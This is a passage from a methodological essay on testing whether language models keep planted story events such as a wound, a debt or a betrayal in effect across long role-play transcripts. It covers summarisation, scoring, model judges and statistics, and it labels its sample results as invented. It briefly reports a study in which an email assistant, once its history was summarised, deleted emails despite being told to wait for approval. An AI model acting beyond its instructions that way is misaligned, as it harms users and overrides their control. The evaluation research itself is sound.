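where a is the number of rounds since the system created the memory, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the numbers of rounds since each time it retrieved it. Ten rounds after the stabbing, a memory of the wound that nothing has called up scores about 0.000005. A remark about salt that the system retrieved once, ten rounds ago, scores at least 0.09. When space runs out, the wound goes first. This suits a player's new phone number, which keeps coming up, better than a debt that stays silent until the moneylender walks in.

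The system did well on direct questions. In conversations averaging 600 turns, it supplied nine memories for each multiple-choice question, and its best version answered 84% correctly. Chen and colleagues also inserted facts into dialogues, later added a line meant to evoke them, and compared the model's reply with an ideal one. On this test the system scored only 1.52 out of 5, though still better than three rival systems. The two scales aren't comparable, the facts were everyday ones such as a favourite fruit, and the distances between the facts and the later lines weren't reported. But the second procedure is close to a distance test, and a tester could adapt it by planting a fact with consequences, such as a debt.

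Summaries can make distance matter even for a model that uses its whole context evenly. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which each new summary replaces the old one and the text since then, so the next summary is made from that summary and not from the original story. The more story that follows a stabbing, the more rounds of summarizing the wound has to survive. If each round has an 80% chance of keeping the wound, the chance that it survives five rounds is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

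In practice, the chance can be much lower. Wang and colleagues planted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" in long conversations and had several programs shorten them. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. Keeping only the five latest turns saved almost none. For one set of conversations, the best summarisers kept about 90% of the instructions at 10,000 tokens and fewer as the input grew, while the summaries stayed about the same length. A summariser may well treat a stabbing as part of the plot and keep it more often than a side instruction, so these rates show that heavy loss is possible but are not estimates for stories.

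The same researchers also tested a reminder. An assistant told to wait for approval deleted emails in none of 100 sessions before its history was summarised, and in 30 afterwards. The summary had omitted the instruction in 28 of those 30. Restating the instruction in the next message reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so even a reminder at the very end didn't always work.

The tester should log the exact text that reached the model in each run, its length, and whether the stabbing appeared in full, in a summary or not at all. This log helps distinguish a wound lost in a summary from one that the model ignored. A summary that reads "the merchant was attacked at the inn" needs its own label because it mentions the attack but omits the injury to the hand. If a service starts to summarise only at 150,000 tokens, as Anthropic's compaction does by default, it would not summarise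 any run in the grid, so the test could not assess its summaries.

Many services don't show what text they send to the model. Testing them is still useful to players, who care whether a character's wound lasts rather than why it disappeared. But the result applies only to the product as it was that day, and the test can't separate the effects of the model, memory and settings.

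## How should the continuation be scored?

The score should measure how the planted event affects the scene, not whether the continuation mentions it. If a wounded merchant hits a guard as though unhurt, the wound has had no effect on the story, even if the narrator describes the merchant's bandage.

### A four-step scale

Each continuation below follows the line in which the merchant aims at the guard and shoots. Earlier in the story, a thief's knife left the fingers of the merchant's right hand stiff and weak.

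| Score | Meaning | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent or contradicted | "The arrow takes the guard in the thigh, and he falls just short of the bell." |
| 1 | Mentioned without effect | "The bandage on the merchant's right hand shows white as he lets go. The arrow takes the guard in the thigh, and he falls just short of the bell." |
| 2 | Weakened effect | "His stiff fingers fumble the string, and pain runs up to his elbow. The arrow still takes the guard in the thigh, and he falls just short of the bell." |
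| 3 | Full effect | "His fingers give way at half draw. The arrow skids across the yard, and the guard reaches the bell." |

If the injured hand changes the outcome or forces the merchant to act differently, the continuation scores 3. If the injury only makes the shot slower, harder or more painful, it scores 2. A continuation that denies the injury ("his right hand was as strong as ever") scores 0 even though it mentions the hand, and the judge notes that it contradicts the story.

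A continuation is harder to score when it shows the effect without mentioning the cause: "The merchant swaps the bow over, draws with his left hand and shoots. The arrow hits the doorpost, and the bell begins to ring." This scores 3 even though it doesn't mention a knife, bandage or pain, because a right-handed archer has little other reason to change hands in an emergency.

A plain miss is more ambiguous. "The arrow goes wide" could result from a wounded hand, but the merchant misses about half the time at this range even with healthy hands. The judge should mark the miss "unclear" and record it for comparison with the version that has no wound. In the matched event, where a ring steadies his fingers, a plain hit is the unclear result.

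The debt and the betrayal need their own examples, which the tester should write before seeing any results:

| Score | The moneylender opens his ledger | The companion walks in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | He pours wine and asks about the price of salt. | He slaps the merchant on the back and orders supper. |
| 1 | He remarks that the merchant owes him 200 silver, then pours wine and asks about the price of salt. | He jokes about the grey horse and orders supper. |
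| 2 | He asks for the silver, then says that next year will do. | He mumbles an apology, then chats like an old friend. |
| 3 | He won't discuss anything else until he has the silver. | He stays near the door and watches the merchant's hands. |

A moneylender who reads the page and tears up the note also scores 3, because the debt determines what he does. But if he tears it up in 90 of 100 continuations, the model is letting harms go without consequences, even though each scene makes sense on its own. The judge should therefore record forgiveness separately.

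The tester should report the share of continuations that received each score as well as the average. A model that scores 0 half the time and 3 the other half has the same average as one that scores 1 and 2 equally often, but only the first ever loses track of the wound completely.

### Why word searches fail

A keyword search for "bandage", "knife" or "right hand" would credit the continuation that scores 1 but not the left-handed shot. It would also accept "his right hand was as strong as ever".

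*ATANT v1.1* (2026) criticises a similar shortcut in LoCoMo, a widely used test of memory in long conversations. In LoCoMo's largest group of questions, 42% of the total, an answer counts as correct if it contains a fragment of the reference answer, which rewards long answers and lucky phrasing.

*Locomo-Plus* (2026) instead has a judge decide whether a reply respects something implied earlier in the conversation, and accepts any reply that does. This suits stories better because they can reflect the same injury in several ways. A wounded archer can miss, switch hands or give the bow to someone else.

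### When silence is a lapse

There is already a clear rule for outright contradictions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Stories Evolve*, tested 12 models on interactive stories of up to 20 steps. A step counts as inconsistent only if three conditions hold:

- The starting situation or an earlier passage establishes a fact, either openly or by unavoidable implication.
- The new passage establishes a conflicting claim about the same thing at the same time.
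- The new passage contains no transition that reconciles the two.

If the merchant's fingers are weak at midnight and "quick and strong" a minute later, with no healer in between, all three conditions hold.

A moneylender who pours wine and talks about salt breaks none of these rules, because creditors can pour wine. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that missing information is not an inconsistency. That makes sense for their purpose, since no passage can mention everything that a story has established. But a distance test is largely about omissions, so it needs a condition about relevance in place of the conflicting claim. Silence is a lapse if:

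1. The transcript established the event and a consequence that should last.
2. Neither the transcript nor the continuation resolved it.
3. The test scene gave the event a reason to matter.
4. The continuation went past the point where it should have mattered.

In the moneylender's scene, the open ledger gives him a reason to mention the debt. To avoid relying on personal taste when judging his silence, the tester can use the expectations that readers wrote down for the test scene when they checked the planted events. If eight out of ten expected him to raise the debt, his silence counts as a lapse. If only four did, the scene needs rewriting.

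The last condition covers continuations that stop too soon. If the text ends with the moneylender running a finger down the page, the tester can add a neutral line such as "The merchant waits" and let the model write one more turn. The line has to be the same in every version.

Some apparent lapses are deliberate. If the moneylender pours wine while his sons quietly bolt the door, the bolted door is the effect of the debt. Li and colleagues concede that their checker for finished stories can't tell an intentional contradiction, such as a surprise ending, from a mistake. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) includes a scoring guide for training a story model that doesn't count quoted lies, disputed testimony or dreams as contradictions. A distance test should do the same. If the companion backs towards the door and says "I never sold you to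 anyone", he is lying about the betrayal, and the score is 3.

### What the judge should read

The judge needs the planted event, any passage that settles it, the test scene and the continuation, which together fit on a page or two. Adding the rest of the transcript would give the judge the same problem with long text that the model under test has.

Wan and Chen had DeepSeek-V4-Pro look for contradictions in complete stories. It reported an average of 3.7 per story at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000, so it reported only two and a half times as many in stories five times as long. Wan and Chen conclude that the judge could not list every contradiction in such a long text, although the later chapters could also have contained fewer of them.

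To work around this, they put a marker before the last few chapters (roughly 10,000 words). The judge still read the whole story but reported a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages came after the marker. It therefore had to list errors from about the same amount of text, however long the story was.

They then tested this method by planting 120 pairs of openly contradictory statements. The judge reported 119 of them in the right category, including pairs about 101,000 words apart. So this judge's main difficulty was probably listing many errors, not finding a distant fact. A weaker judge had found 93% of the planted contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words, but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000.

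A judge like the weaker one could hide an effect of distance. Suppose the wound actually lapses in 30% of continuations of short transcripts and 53% of continuations of long ones, and the judge must find the wound in the transcript before it can report a lapse. It would report lapses in 0.93 × 30% = 28% of continuations of the short transcripts and 0.53 × 53% = 28% of continuations of the long ones.

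The risk is smaller with a judge as good as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the planted statements were conspicuous, and a clean shot by a man with a bad hand is easier to overlook. Leaving out the filler also costs much less.

Human readers also miss planted errors. Li and colleagues paid two professional web novelists to look for 1,000 planted errors in 200 stories. The novelists found 17.1% of them, less than a third of what the model checker found. They earned a dollar per story and finished within two days, so more careful readers might have done better.

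*EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for simulating the worlds of novels, also restricts what judges read. It uses 20 measures, and each judge receives only the material and scoring guide for one of them.

A judge who sees only a short extract can't know whether the merchant's hand healed somewhere in the filler, so the tester has to rule that out when checking the filler. In live play, where nobody wrote the filler in advance, the judge can consult a ledger of unresolved facts instead.

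### Blinding and agreement

Leaving out the transcript also hides the distance. A judge who knew that the stabbing was 300 turns ago might be more forgiving of a clean shot, or might look harder for a lapse. The tester should also shuffle the continuations and remove the model names. Clues can still get through, such as when the narrator mentions the fortieth lot of the auction. To check whether the blinding worked, the tester can ask the judges to guess whether each event was near or far, and see if they do better than chance.

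Chen and colleagues hid the models' names from their judges, but that may not be enough to prevent bias, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro was both a judge and one of the models tested. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), earlier research found that model judges favour their own output, and that they prefer longer answers more strongly than people do. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bookmarks*, a memory system for role-play, avoided self-preference by choosing a judge that was not among the tested models.

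Before relying on a model judge, at least two people should score the same sample independently. Simple agreement can look better than it is when most continuations get the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two scorers each label 90% of continuations as lapses. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, which is poor. For the four-step scale, weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement between 2 and 3 less than one between 0 and 3.

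In *When Stories Evolve*, the majority verdict of three model judges matched human labels on 85.7% of 120 stories. Agreement is probably lower on difficult cases, because the sample left out every story on which a judge had been uncertain. In about a third of the stories that the judges found inconsistent, no two judges agreed on the type of the first contradiction.

Peng and colleagues got closer agreement with simpler questions. Their judge compared a character's predicted next action with the original and gave separate yes-or-no verdicts on emotion, intent, reasoning, stance and content. It agreed with people 93.7% of the time, on 200 cases for each question. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the four-step scale is easy to divide in the same way:

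- Does the continuation mention the wound?
- Does the wound make the shot slower, harder or more painful?
- Does it change the outcome or force the merchant to act differently?

The judge should give evidence for every answer. Chen and colleagues required a judge to name the earlier fact, the conflicting claim, the reason they can't both be true, and the missing transition. If the continuation simply stops mentioning a hand wound, the judge can point to the moment when the wound should have made a difference.

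The tester should also measure how often the judge reports an effect that isn't there. Wan and Chen included 24 pairs of consistent statements, and their judge reported 6 of them as contradictions of the type it was checking for. In a distance test, the tester can take continuations from the transcript in which a glover only measured the merchant's hand and give them to the judge with the knife passage attached. If 15% of these score 2 or 3, a similar share of the apparent effects in the wound transcripts may be coincidence.

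### Judges that prefer mild outcomes

A judge that tends to soften consequences could miss the same tendency in the model under test. For example, it might accept a moneylender waiting another year as natural and give the continuation a 3.

*BiasScope* (2026) defines sentiment bias as a judge's systematic preference for positive or negative feeling in a text, regardless of its quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases, including this one, and found that even strong judges were highly susceptible to several. Both papers study judging the quality of answers, which is a different task from deciding whether a wound affected a shot. They are a reason to check for sentiment bias here, but they don't show how large it would be.

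*Judging the Judges* (2026) shows how such a check could work. Two people and five model judges compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and other formatting. The people preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, and four of the five models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. With only 30 pairs, chance could explain the smallest of these gaps but not the largest.

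For a distance test, each pair should contain two continuations that differ in mood but show the same effect. In one continuation, the merchant laughs, shakes his head and hands the bow to the cook. In the other, the string tears his wound open, and he drops the bow. Both score 3 because the wound stops him from taking the shot. If people give a 3 to both versions in each pair, but the model judge gives a 3 to 95% of the gentle versions and only 75% of the grim ones, the judge is biased towards mild outcomes.

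The tester should also include pairs at the lower steps, and compare the judge's scores with people's scores separately for harms and matched events. Suppose the judge scores a 1 as a 2 in 20% of the wound continuations and 5% of the ring continuations. The wound would then look more consequential than it was, and the results would understate the softening.

### Events that the story has settled

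The judge also needs to score the resolved versions, so that a model gains nothing by bringing up every old injury. In these versions, lower scores are better. A 1 is harmless, because a healed hand can still have a scar, but a 2 or 3 is a false alarm, like the needless reminders that Zhang and colleagues counted in assistants.

*Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) describes a memory system for assistants that keeps the record of a resolved commitment but stops giving it extra weight. Likewise, the moneylender may remember the loan, as long as he doesn't ask for the silver again.

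A simple combined score is the share of unresolved versions with an effect (a 2 or 3) minus the same share for resolved versions. A model that makes the merchant's hand fail in 95% of the unresolved versions and 90% of the resolved ones gets 5 points. A model with rates of 70% and 5% gets 65. The two shares should still appear separately, because a model gets zero whether the wound never has an effect or always has one.

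## Which results would tell a position effect from a tendency to let harms lapse?

Comparing harms with matched events is the clearest way to tell the two apart. If the merchant's ring stops steadying his hand at the same distances at which the wound stops weakening it, the model is probably losing events because of their position in the transcript. If the ring keeps working at every distance but the wound lapses, the model is softening harms. A mixture of the two is also fairly easy to recognise. It is much harder to tell whether softening grows with distance, because the answer can depend on how the tester measures the difference between results for harms and matched events.

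### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own when the transcripts are the same length and the model receives them in full. Cells with the same letter show a pattern that two or more explanations predict.

| Explanation | Carry-through of harms | Carry-through of matched events | Recall | Reminder just before the test scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position effect | Falls with distance (A) | Falls with distance | Usually falls with distance | Helps much more when the event is far back |
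| Recall without use | Low at every distance (B) | Low at every distance | High at every distance (D) | Helps about equally near and far (E) |
| Constant softening | Low at every distance (B) | High at every distance (C) | High at every distance (D) | Helps about equally near and far (E) |
| Softening that grows with distance | Falls with distance (A) | High at every distance (C) | High at every distance (D) | Depends on why softening grows |

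A tester who plants only wounds can't tell a position effect from softening that increases with distance, because both make the wound lapse more often the further back it is planted. The tester also can't tell constant softening from a general failure to use what the model recalls. Planting the ring as well separates the explanations in both cases.

A wrong answer to a recall question about an old wound is good evidence of a position effect, but a right answer doesn't rule one out. In tests of assistants, recall stayed almost perfect while unprompted use of the same facts fell with distance. If the model brings up both the wound and the harmless ring less often as distance grows, but still recalls them when asked, then distance matters and harm isn't the reason.

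The last cell of the table has no single prediction because softening could grow for different reasons. If the model treats an old wound as no longer relevant, a sentence saying that the hand is still stiff should make the wound matter again in the story. If the characters have become milder over a long story, as they did in the dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, that sentence may have little effect. The length of the story would then be the cause, and even a recent wound would lapse more often in a long transcript than in a short one.

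### A model for mixed results

Real results will probably be a mixture. Suppose a tester runs many scenarios, each with its own characters, planted events and test scene, and counts a continuation as carry-through if it scores 2 or 3 on the four-step scale. The invented results are:

| Distance in tokens | Matched events | Harms | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92% | 74% | 18 | 1.40 |
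| 8,000 | 85% | 66% | 19 | 1.07 |
| 32,000 | 70% | 50% | 20 | 0.85 |
| 96,000 | 55% | 36% | 19 | 0.78 |

Matched events lose 37 points between the shortest and the longest distance, which a tendency to let harms lapse can't explain. Harms are already 18 points behind matched events at 1,000 tokens, a distance too short to have much effect, so this model seems to have both problems.

The last column uses log-odds, the usual scale for analysing yes-or-no results. If p is the rate of carry-through, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 74% has 1.05 and 92% has 2.44. Unlike percentages, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a statistical model can add effects together without predicting a rate above 100%. The model for a distance test is

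log-odds of carry-through = baseline + harm + distance + harm × distance + scenario,

or, in symbols,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁H + b₂D + b₃HD + u.

H is 1 for a harm and 0 for a matched event. D is the number of times the distance has doubled from 1,000 tokens, so it is 0 at 1,000 tokens, 3 at 8,000, 5 at 32,000 and about 6.6 at 96,000. Straight lines through the invented log-odds give these values:

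- **Baseline (b₀ = 2.56).** This is the level for a matched event at 1,000 tokens, equivalent to about 93%. A general failure to use what the model recalls would make it low.
- **Harm (b₁ = −1.38).** This is how far harms lag behind matched events at 1,000 tokens. A softening tendency that is present from the start appears here.
- **Distance (b₂ = −0.34).** This is how much matched events lose each time the distance doubles. A position effect appears here.
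- **Harm × distance (b₃ = +0.10).** This is how the harms' disadvantage changes with each doubling. A negative value would mean that softening grows, and a positive one that it fades.
- **Scenario (u).** Some scenes make the consequence easier to write than others, whatever the event or distance. This term raises or lowers all the results of one scenario together. It is a random effect, meaning that the model treats the scenarios as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much they vary.

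*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) uses the same kind of term for questions, so that hard questions don't distort the comparison. Such differences can be large. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, differences between papers accounted for about a quarter of the variation in log-odds. The harm term may also need to vary between scenarios, because a model might drop most debts but hardly any betrayals.

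A coefficient in log-odds is hard to picture, so the tester should convert it to percentages. The harm term of −1.38 lowers a rate of 93% to 76%, a loss of 17 points, and a rate of 50% to 20%, a loss of 30 points.

### Does the softening grow with distance?

The invented results support three different answers:

- In percentage points, softening is constant. The gap is 18 points at 1,000 tokens and 19 at 96,000.
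- In log-odds, it fades. The gap shrinks from 1.40 to 0.78. Counting lapses gives the same answer, since harms lapse 3.3 times as often as matched events at the shortest distance (26% against 8%) and only 1.4 times as often at the longest (64% against 45%).
- As a share of the matched events' rate, it grows. Harms have their effect 80% as often as matched events at 1,000 tokens and 65% as often at 96,000.

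Researchers who study human memory have argued about this problem for decades. *Measuring forgetting* (Elliott, Isaac and Muhlert, 2014) gives an example from the psychologist Alan Baddeley, in which one group falls from 80 correct answers out of 100 to 50 and another from 70 to 40. The second group forgets a larger share of what it first knew, but the first group's errors rise by a larger percentage, 150% (from 20 to 50) compared with 100% (from 30 to 60).

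More data would not settle the matter. With 750 independent results behind each percentage, the gap would change by 1 point between the shortest and longest distances (95% confidence interval about −5 to +7), while the fall in log-odds would be 0.62 (about 0.25 to 0.99). A careful tester could therefore use the same continuations to report both that the gap in points had hardly changed and that softening had clearly faded.

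Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, explain where the contradiction comes from. In their example, people who learned a word list well lose 16 percentage points of recall over a longer delay, and people who learned it poorly lose 30. Memory strength may still have dropped equally in both groups, because the relationship between strength and recall is probably not linear.

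In a simple picture of the merchant's case, the wound changes the shot only if its influence on the model exceeds a threshold. The number of wounds that drop below the threshold then depends on how many were just above it and how much influence they all lost. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025) makes this argument about human recall.

Harms lapsed in about 19 more scenes out of every hundred at each distance. That is safe to report because it only describes counts, and it is also what matters to a player. Saying that the model's tendency to soften fades with distance goes beyond the counts and requires an assumption about how that tendency turns into lapses. For example, if softening were a constant 1.40 in log-odds, harms would have scored 74%, 58%, 37% and 23% in the invented test, and the gap would have grown from 18 to 32 points.

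Another approach is to measure how far back an event must move for its rate to drop from one level to another. Loftus (1985) proposed this for human memory in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, using time instead of distance. Both curves cover the range from 74% to 55%. The rate for harms falls through that range over roughly 23,000 tokens, compared with roughly 70,000 for matched events, so by this measure it falls about three times as fast for harms.

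But the harms make that drop between 1,000 and about 24,000 tokens, while the matched events make it between about 26,000 and 96,000, where both curves are flatter. Elliott and colleagues raise the same objection to Loftus's method, which compares memories of different ages. If the tester counts doublings of distance instead of tokens, the order reverses, because the drop takes more than four doublings for harms and about two for matched events. Psychologists still disagree on the original question of whether better learning slows forgetting. Loftus concluded that it does, while Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* that it makes no difference.

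### Patterns that survive a change of scale

According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a suitable change of scale can remove any interaction in which the two lines on a graph don't cross, but not one in which they do. If the wound affected the shot more often than the ring did at 1,000 tokens and less often at 96,000, the order would reverse on every scale. It would then be fair to say that softening grows with distance.

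If matched events stay at, say, 80% throughout while harms fall from 80% to 50%, that is also good evidence that softening grows, even though the lines don't cross, because changing the scale can't make equal scores unequal. This is the pure pattern in the last row of the table of predictions. The invented results are ambiguous because both curves fall and the harms start lower.

Elliott and colleagues recommend avoiding the problem in memory research by giving both groups the same starting level. A distance test can similarly select pairs in which the harm and the matched event score equally at 1,000 tokens. The tester should then rerun the selected pairs at that distance, because some of them will have scored equally by chance. This selection can test only whether softening grows with distance, because it hides softening that is constant at every distance.

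These comparisons work poorly near 0% or 100%. If rings score 99% and wounds 97% at 1,000 tokens, the gap is only 2 points, but in log-odds it is 1.12, almost as large as the gap between 92% and 74%. A few scoring mistakes could create or remove it. With 50 continuations, going from 49 successes to 50 raises the log-odds from 3.9 to infinity.

If the scene is so easy that both events always have their effect at short range, percentage points hide any real difference between them, and a gap that appears at longer range looks like softening that grows with distance. Scenes of moderate difficulty are better, and the tester should publish the raw percentages alongside any statistical model. When scores are near the lower limit, the tester should compare each one with how often the same effect appears by chance in transcripts without the event.

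### How many scenarios the test needs

Comparing two gaps takes a lot of data, because each of the four percentages adds its own noise. Suppose the tester wants to detect a 10-point difference between the gap at a short distance and the gap at a long one. With independent results, the number needed in each of the four cells is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4p(1 − p) / δ².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power). If rates are near 60%, p(1 − p) is 0.24, so detecting a δ of 0.10 takes 7.85 × 0.96 / 0.01, or about 750 items per cell and 3,000 in all. Detecting a single gap of 10 points takes about 750 items in all. With 50 items per cell, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 39 points between the gaps.

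Pairing helps. In a paired test, each scenario appears in all four cells, with the harm and the matched event at both distances, and the tester calculates the change in the gap within each scenario before averaging. A scene that is hard in every version then no longer adds noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions. Adapted to four cells, it becomes

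n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + 4σ² / K) / δ²,

where n is now the number of scenarios and K the number of continuations of each version. The variance between runs of the same version is σ². The variance between scenarios in the true change of the gap is ω², which reflects the fact that distance may affect softening in one story more than in another.

Suppose a quarter of the 0.24 lies between scenarios (0.06), which leaves 0.18 for σ². If a scenario's true rates in any two cells have a correlation of 0.5, then ω² is 4 × 0.06 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.12. The requirements are:

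| Continuations per version | Scenarios needed | Continuations in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660 | 2,640 |
| 4 | 236 | 3,776 |
| 10 | 151 | 6,040 |
| No limit | 95 | No limit |

Generating extra continuations takes less work than writing new scenarios, so ten per version may be worthwhile. But repetition doesn't reduce ω², so the test would still need at least about 95 scenarios, and the merchant's debt, wound and betrayal supply only three.

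Running 10 scenarios 75 times each also produces 750 results per cell, and treating them as independent would give a standard error of 3.6 points for the change in the gap. With the variances above, the correct figure is 11.4 points, so the test would measure those ten stories very precisely but provide little evidence about stories in general.

The same mistake is common elsewhere. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures changes in model behaviour, cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Its analysis resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, instead of treating each paraphrase as new evidence. A distance test should resample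 whole scenarios in the same way. If 150 pairs of events all take place at the same salt auction, the tester should also group them by story. *evalci* (2026), a software library, handles both paired comparisons and repeated answers to the same item.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's replies vary. With the randomness switched off, a scene in which the wound matters 60% of the time might show an effect every time, and a scene with a rate of 40% might never show one. In one of Miller's examples, this removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between questions.

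In a large grid, some comparisons will also look striking by chance. In the Context Rot Evaluation, Zhang and colleagues made 27 comparisons between the end and the middle of the text, with worked solutions as filler. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, only 6 of the drops were statistically significant, and a 24-point drop was not. The tester should therefore choose one main comparison in advance, such as the gap at 1,000 tokens against the gap at 96,000.

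A claim that softening stays constant also needs a limit, set beforehand, on how large a change can be ignored, as in *A Calibrated Instrument*, because a small test will usually show no significant change even if there is one. If that limit had been 10 points, the interval from −5 to +7 would support the claim, at least in percentage points.

### Why the tester should not keep only the remembered events

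Keeping only the runs in which the model answers the recall question correctly can bias a comparison of how it treats remembered harms at different distances. Distance affects recall, so the runs that remain at 96,000 tokens are a different mixture from those at 1,000.

Suppose half the scenarios have a striking event, such as a loan sealed with an oath in blood, and half have a plain one. At 1,000 tokens the model recalls all of them. At 96,000 it still recalls every striking event but only 20% of the plain ones. Distance also lowers carry-through by 10 points in both groups:

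| Carry-through | Striking events | Plain events | All runs | Runs with correct recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 1,000 tokens | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| At 96,000 tokens | 80% | 40% | 60% | 73% |

Among the runs with correct recall, carry-through seems to improve with distance, even though it got worse for both kinds of event, because the plain events, which had less effect to begin with, have mostly dropped out. The comparison between harms and matched events can go wrong in the same way. If the model recalls every ring but only the worst wounds, the tester will compare ordinary rings with exceptional wounds and may miss the softening.

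Social scientists call this post-treatment bias, because the selection depends on something the experiment changed. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, found it in nearly half of 75 political science articles from leading journals. To demonstrate it, they showed 1,234 people a short biography of a judge, and some versions included a sentence saying that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. The added sentence lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. But among people who then placed the judge's politics close to their own, it seemed to raise support by 0.26, and among the rest it seemed to lower support by 0.46. The sentence had changed how conservative the judge appeared, and therefore which people were counted as close to her.

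Coppock (2019) describes a similar problem in a study that emailed questions about voting to election officials. The officials answered 70.5% of emails from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from senders with Latino names. Comparing the friendliness of the replies leaves out the officials who didn't answer. If the least friendly officials ignored emails from senders with Latino names, the remaining replies could look equally friendly.

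Asking the recall question in a separate copy of the transcript prevents priming bias but not post-treatment bias. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the two. Asking people something before the treatment can change how they respond to it (priming bias), while asking afterwards lets the treatment change their answer (post-treatment bias). The separate copy keeps the question from influencing the bow scene, but the distance still influences the answer.

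Unlike a survey, a distance test lets the tester run the same scenario under every condition. It is therefore sounder to keep a whole scenario if the model reliably recalls both its harm and its matched event at every distance, and then use all of that scenario's continuations. The comparison at 96,000 tokens then involves the same stories as the one at 1,000. The result applies only to events that the model remembers well, so the tester should report the full results beside it. Veseli and colleagues could similarly check their nearly flat curves by keeping only the items that a model retrieved at the beginning, in the middle and at the end.

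### What the reminder adds

With the reminder, the tester chooses which runs have the event fresh in the text instead of sorting them by what the model happened to recall. Suppose that at 96,000 tokens the reminder raises the rate for matched events from 55% to 90% and for harms from 36% to 72%, while at 1,000 tokens it adds only a point or two to either. The reminder would then have reversed most of the loss from distance and left an 18-point gap, close to the one at 1,000 tokens. This would be strong evidence for a position effect combined with constant softening.

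If the reminder also closed the gap at both distances, softening would be a weaker explanation, because the model would let harms have consequences when they were prominent enough. If the reminder fully restored matched events at 96,000 tokens but raised harms only from 36% to 45%, something about the long story would be making the model less likely to act on harms in particular.

The matched event needs a reminder too, because models also ignore reminders that have nothing to do with harm. When Zhu and Yuan restated a rule that Gemini-3.1-Pro had broken, the model recovered fully in 53% of 47 cases and not at all in 19%. So a character shooting cleanly right after a sentence about stiff fingers does not by itself show softening. To show it, the model would have to ignore reminders of wounds more often than reminders of rings.

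### Could harms simply be less memorable?

If wounds lapse more often than rings, the reason may be that the model recalls them less reliably, not that it softens harms. Readers' ratings can show that the two events are equally vivid to people, but the model may still recall one less reliably than the other.

A difference in recall may explain part of the gap between harms and matched events. Suppose that at 96,000 tokens the model correctly answers 95% of recall questions about matched events and 90% of those about harms. If an event can have an effect only when the model recalls it, and the model uses recalled harms as readily as recalled matched events, harms should score about 52% (the matched events' 55% × 90 / 95). They score 36%, so the difference in recall explains only 3 of the 19 points.

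The questions have to be hard enough to reveal a difference. If the model gets 99% of them right for both events, the tester can add questions about small details that the two versions share. In the merchant's case, both the knife and the ring were narrow, so a question about whether the object was narrow or broad is equally hard in both versions.

Recall scores can't fully address the objection, because the model may retrieve both events equally well when a question names them but retrieve the ring more readily when nothing mentions it. The reminder is a better check, since it restates both events in sentences of equal length. If the gap remains after the reminder, or already exists when the stabbing is only a page back, memory is unlikely to explain it. If the gap appears only at long distances, comes with poorer recall of harms and disappears with the reminder, the sceptic is probably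 right.
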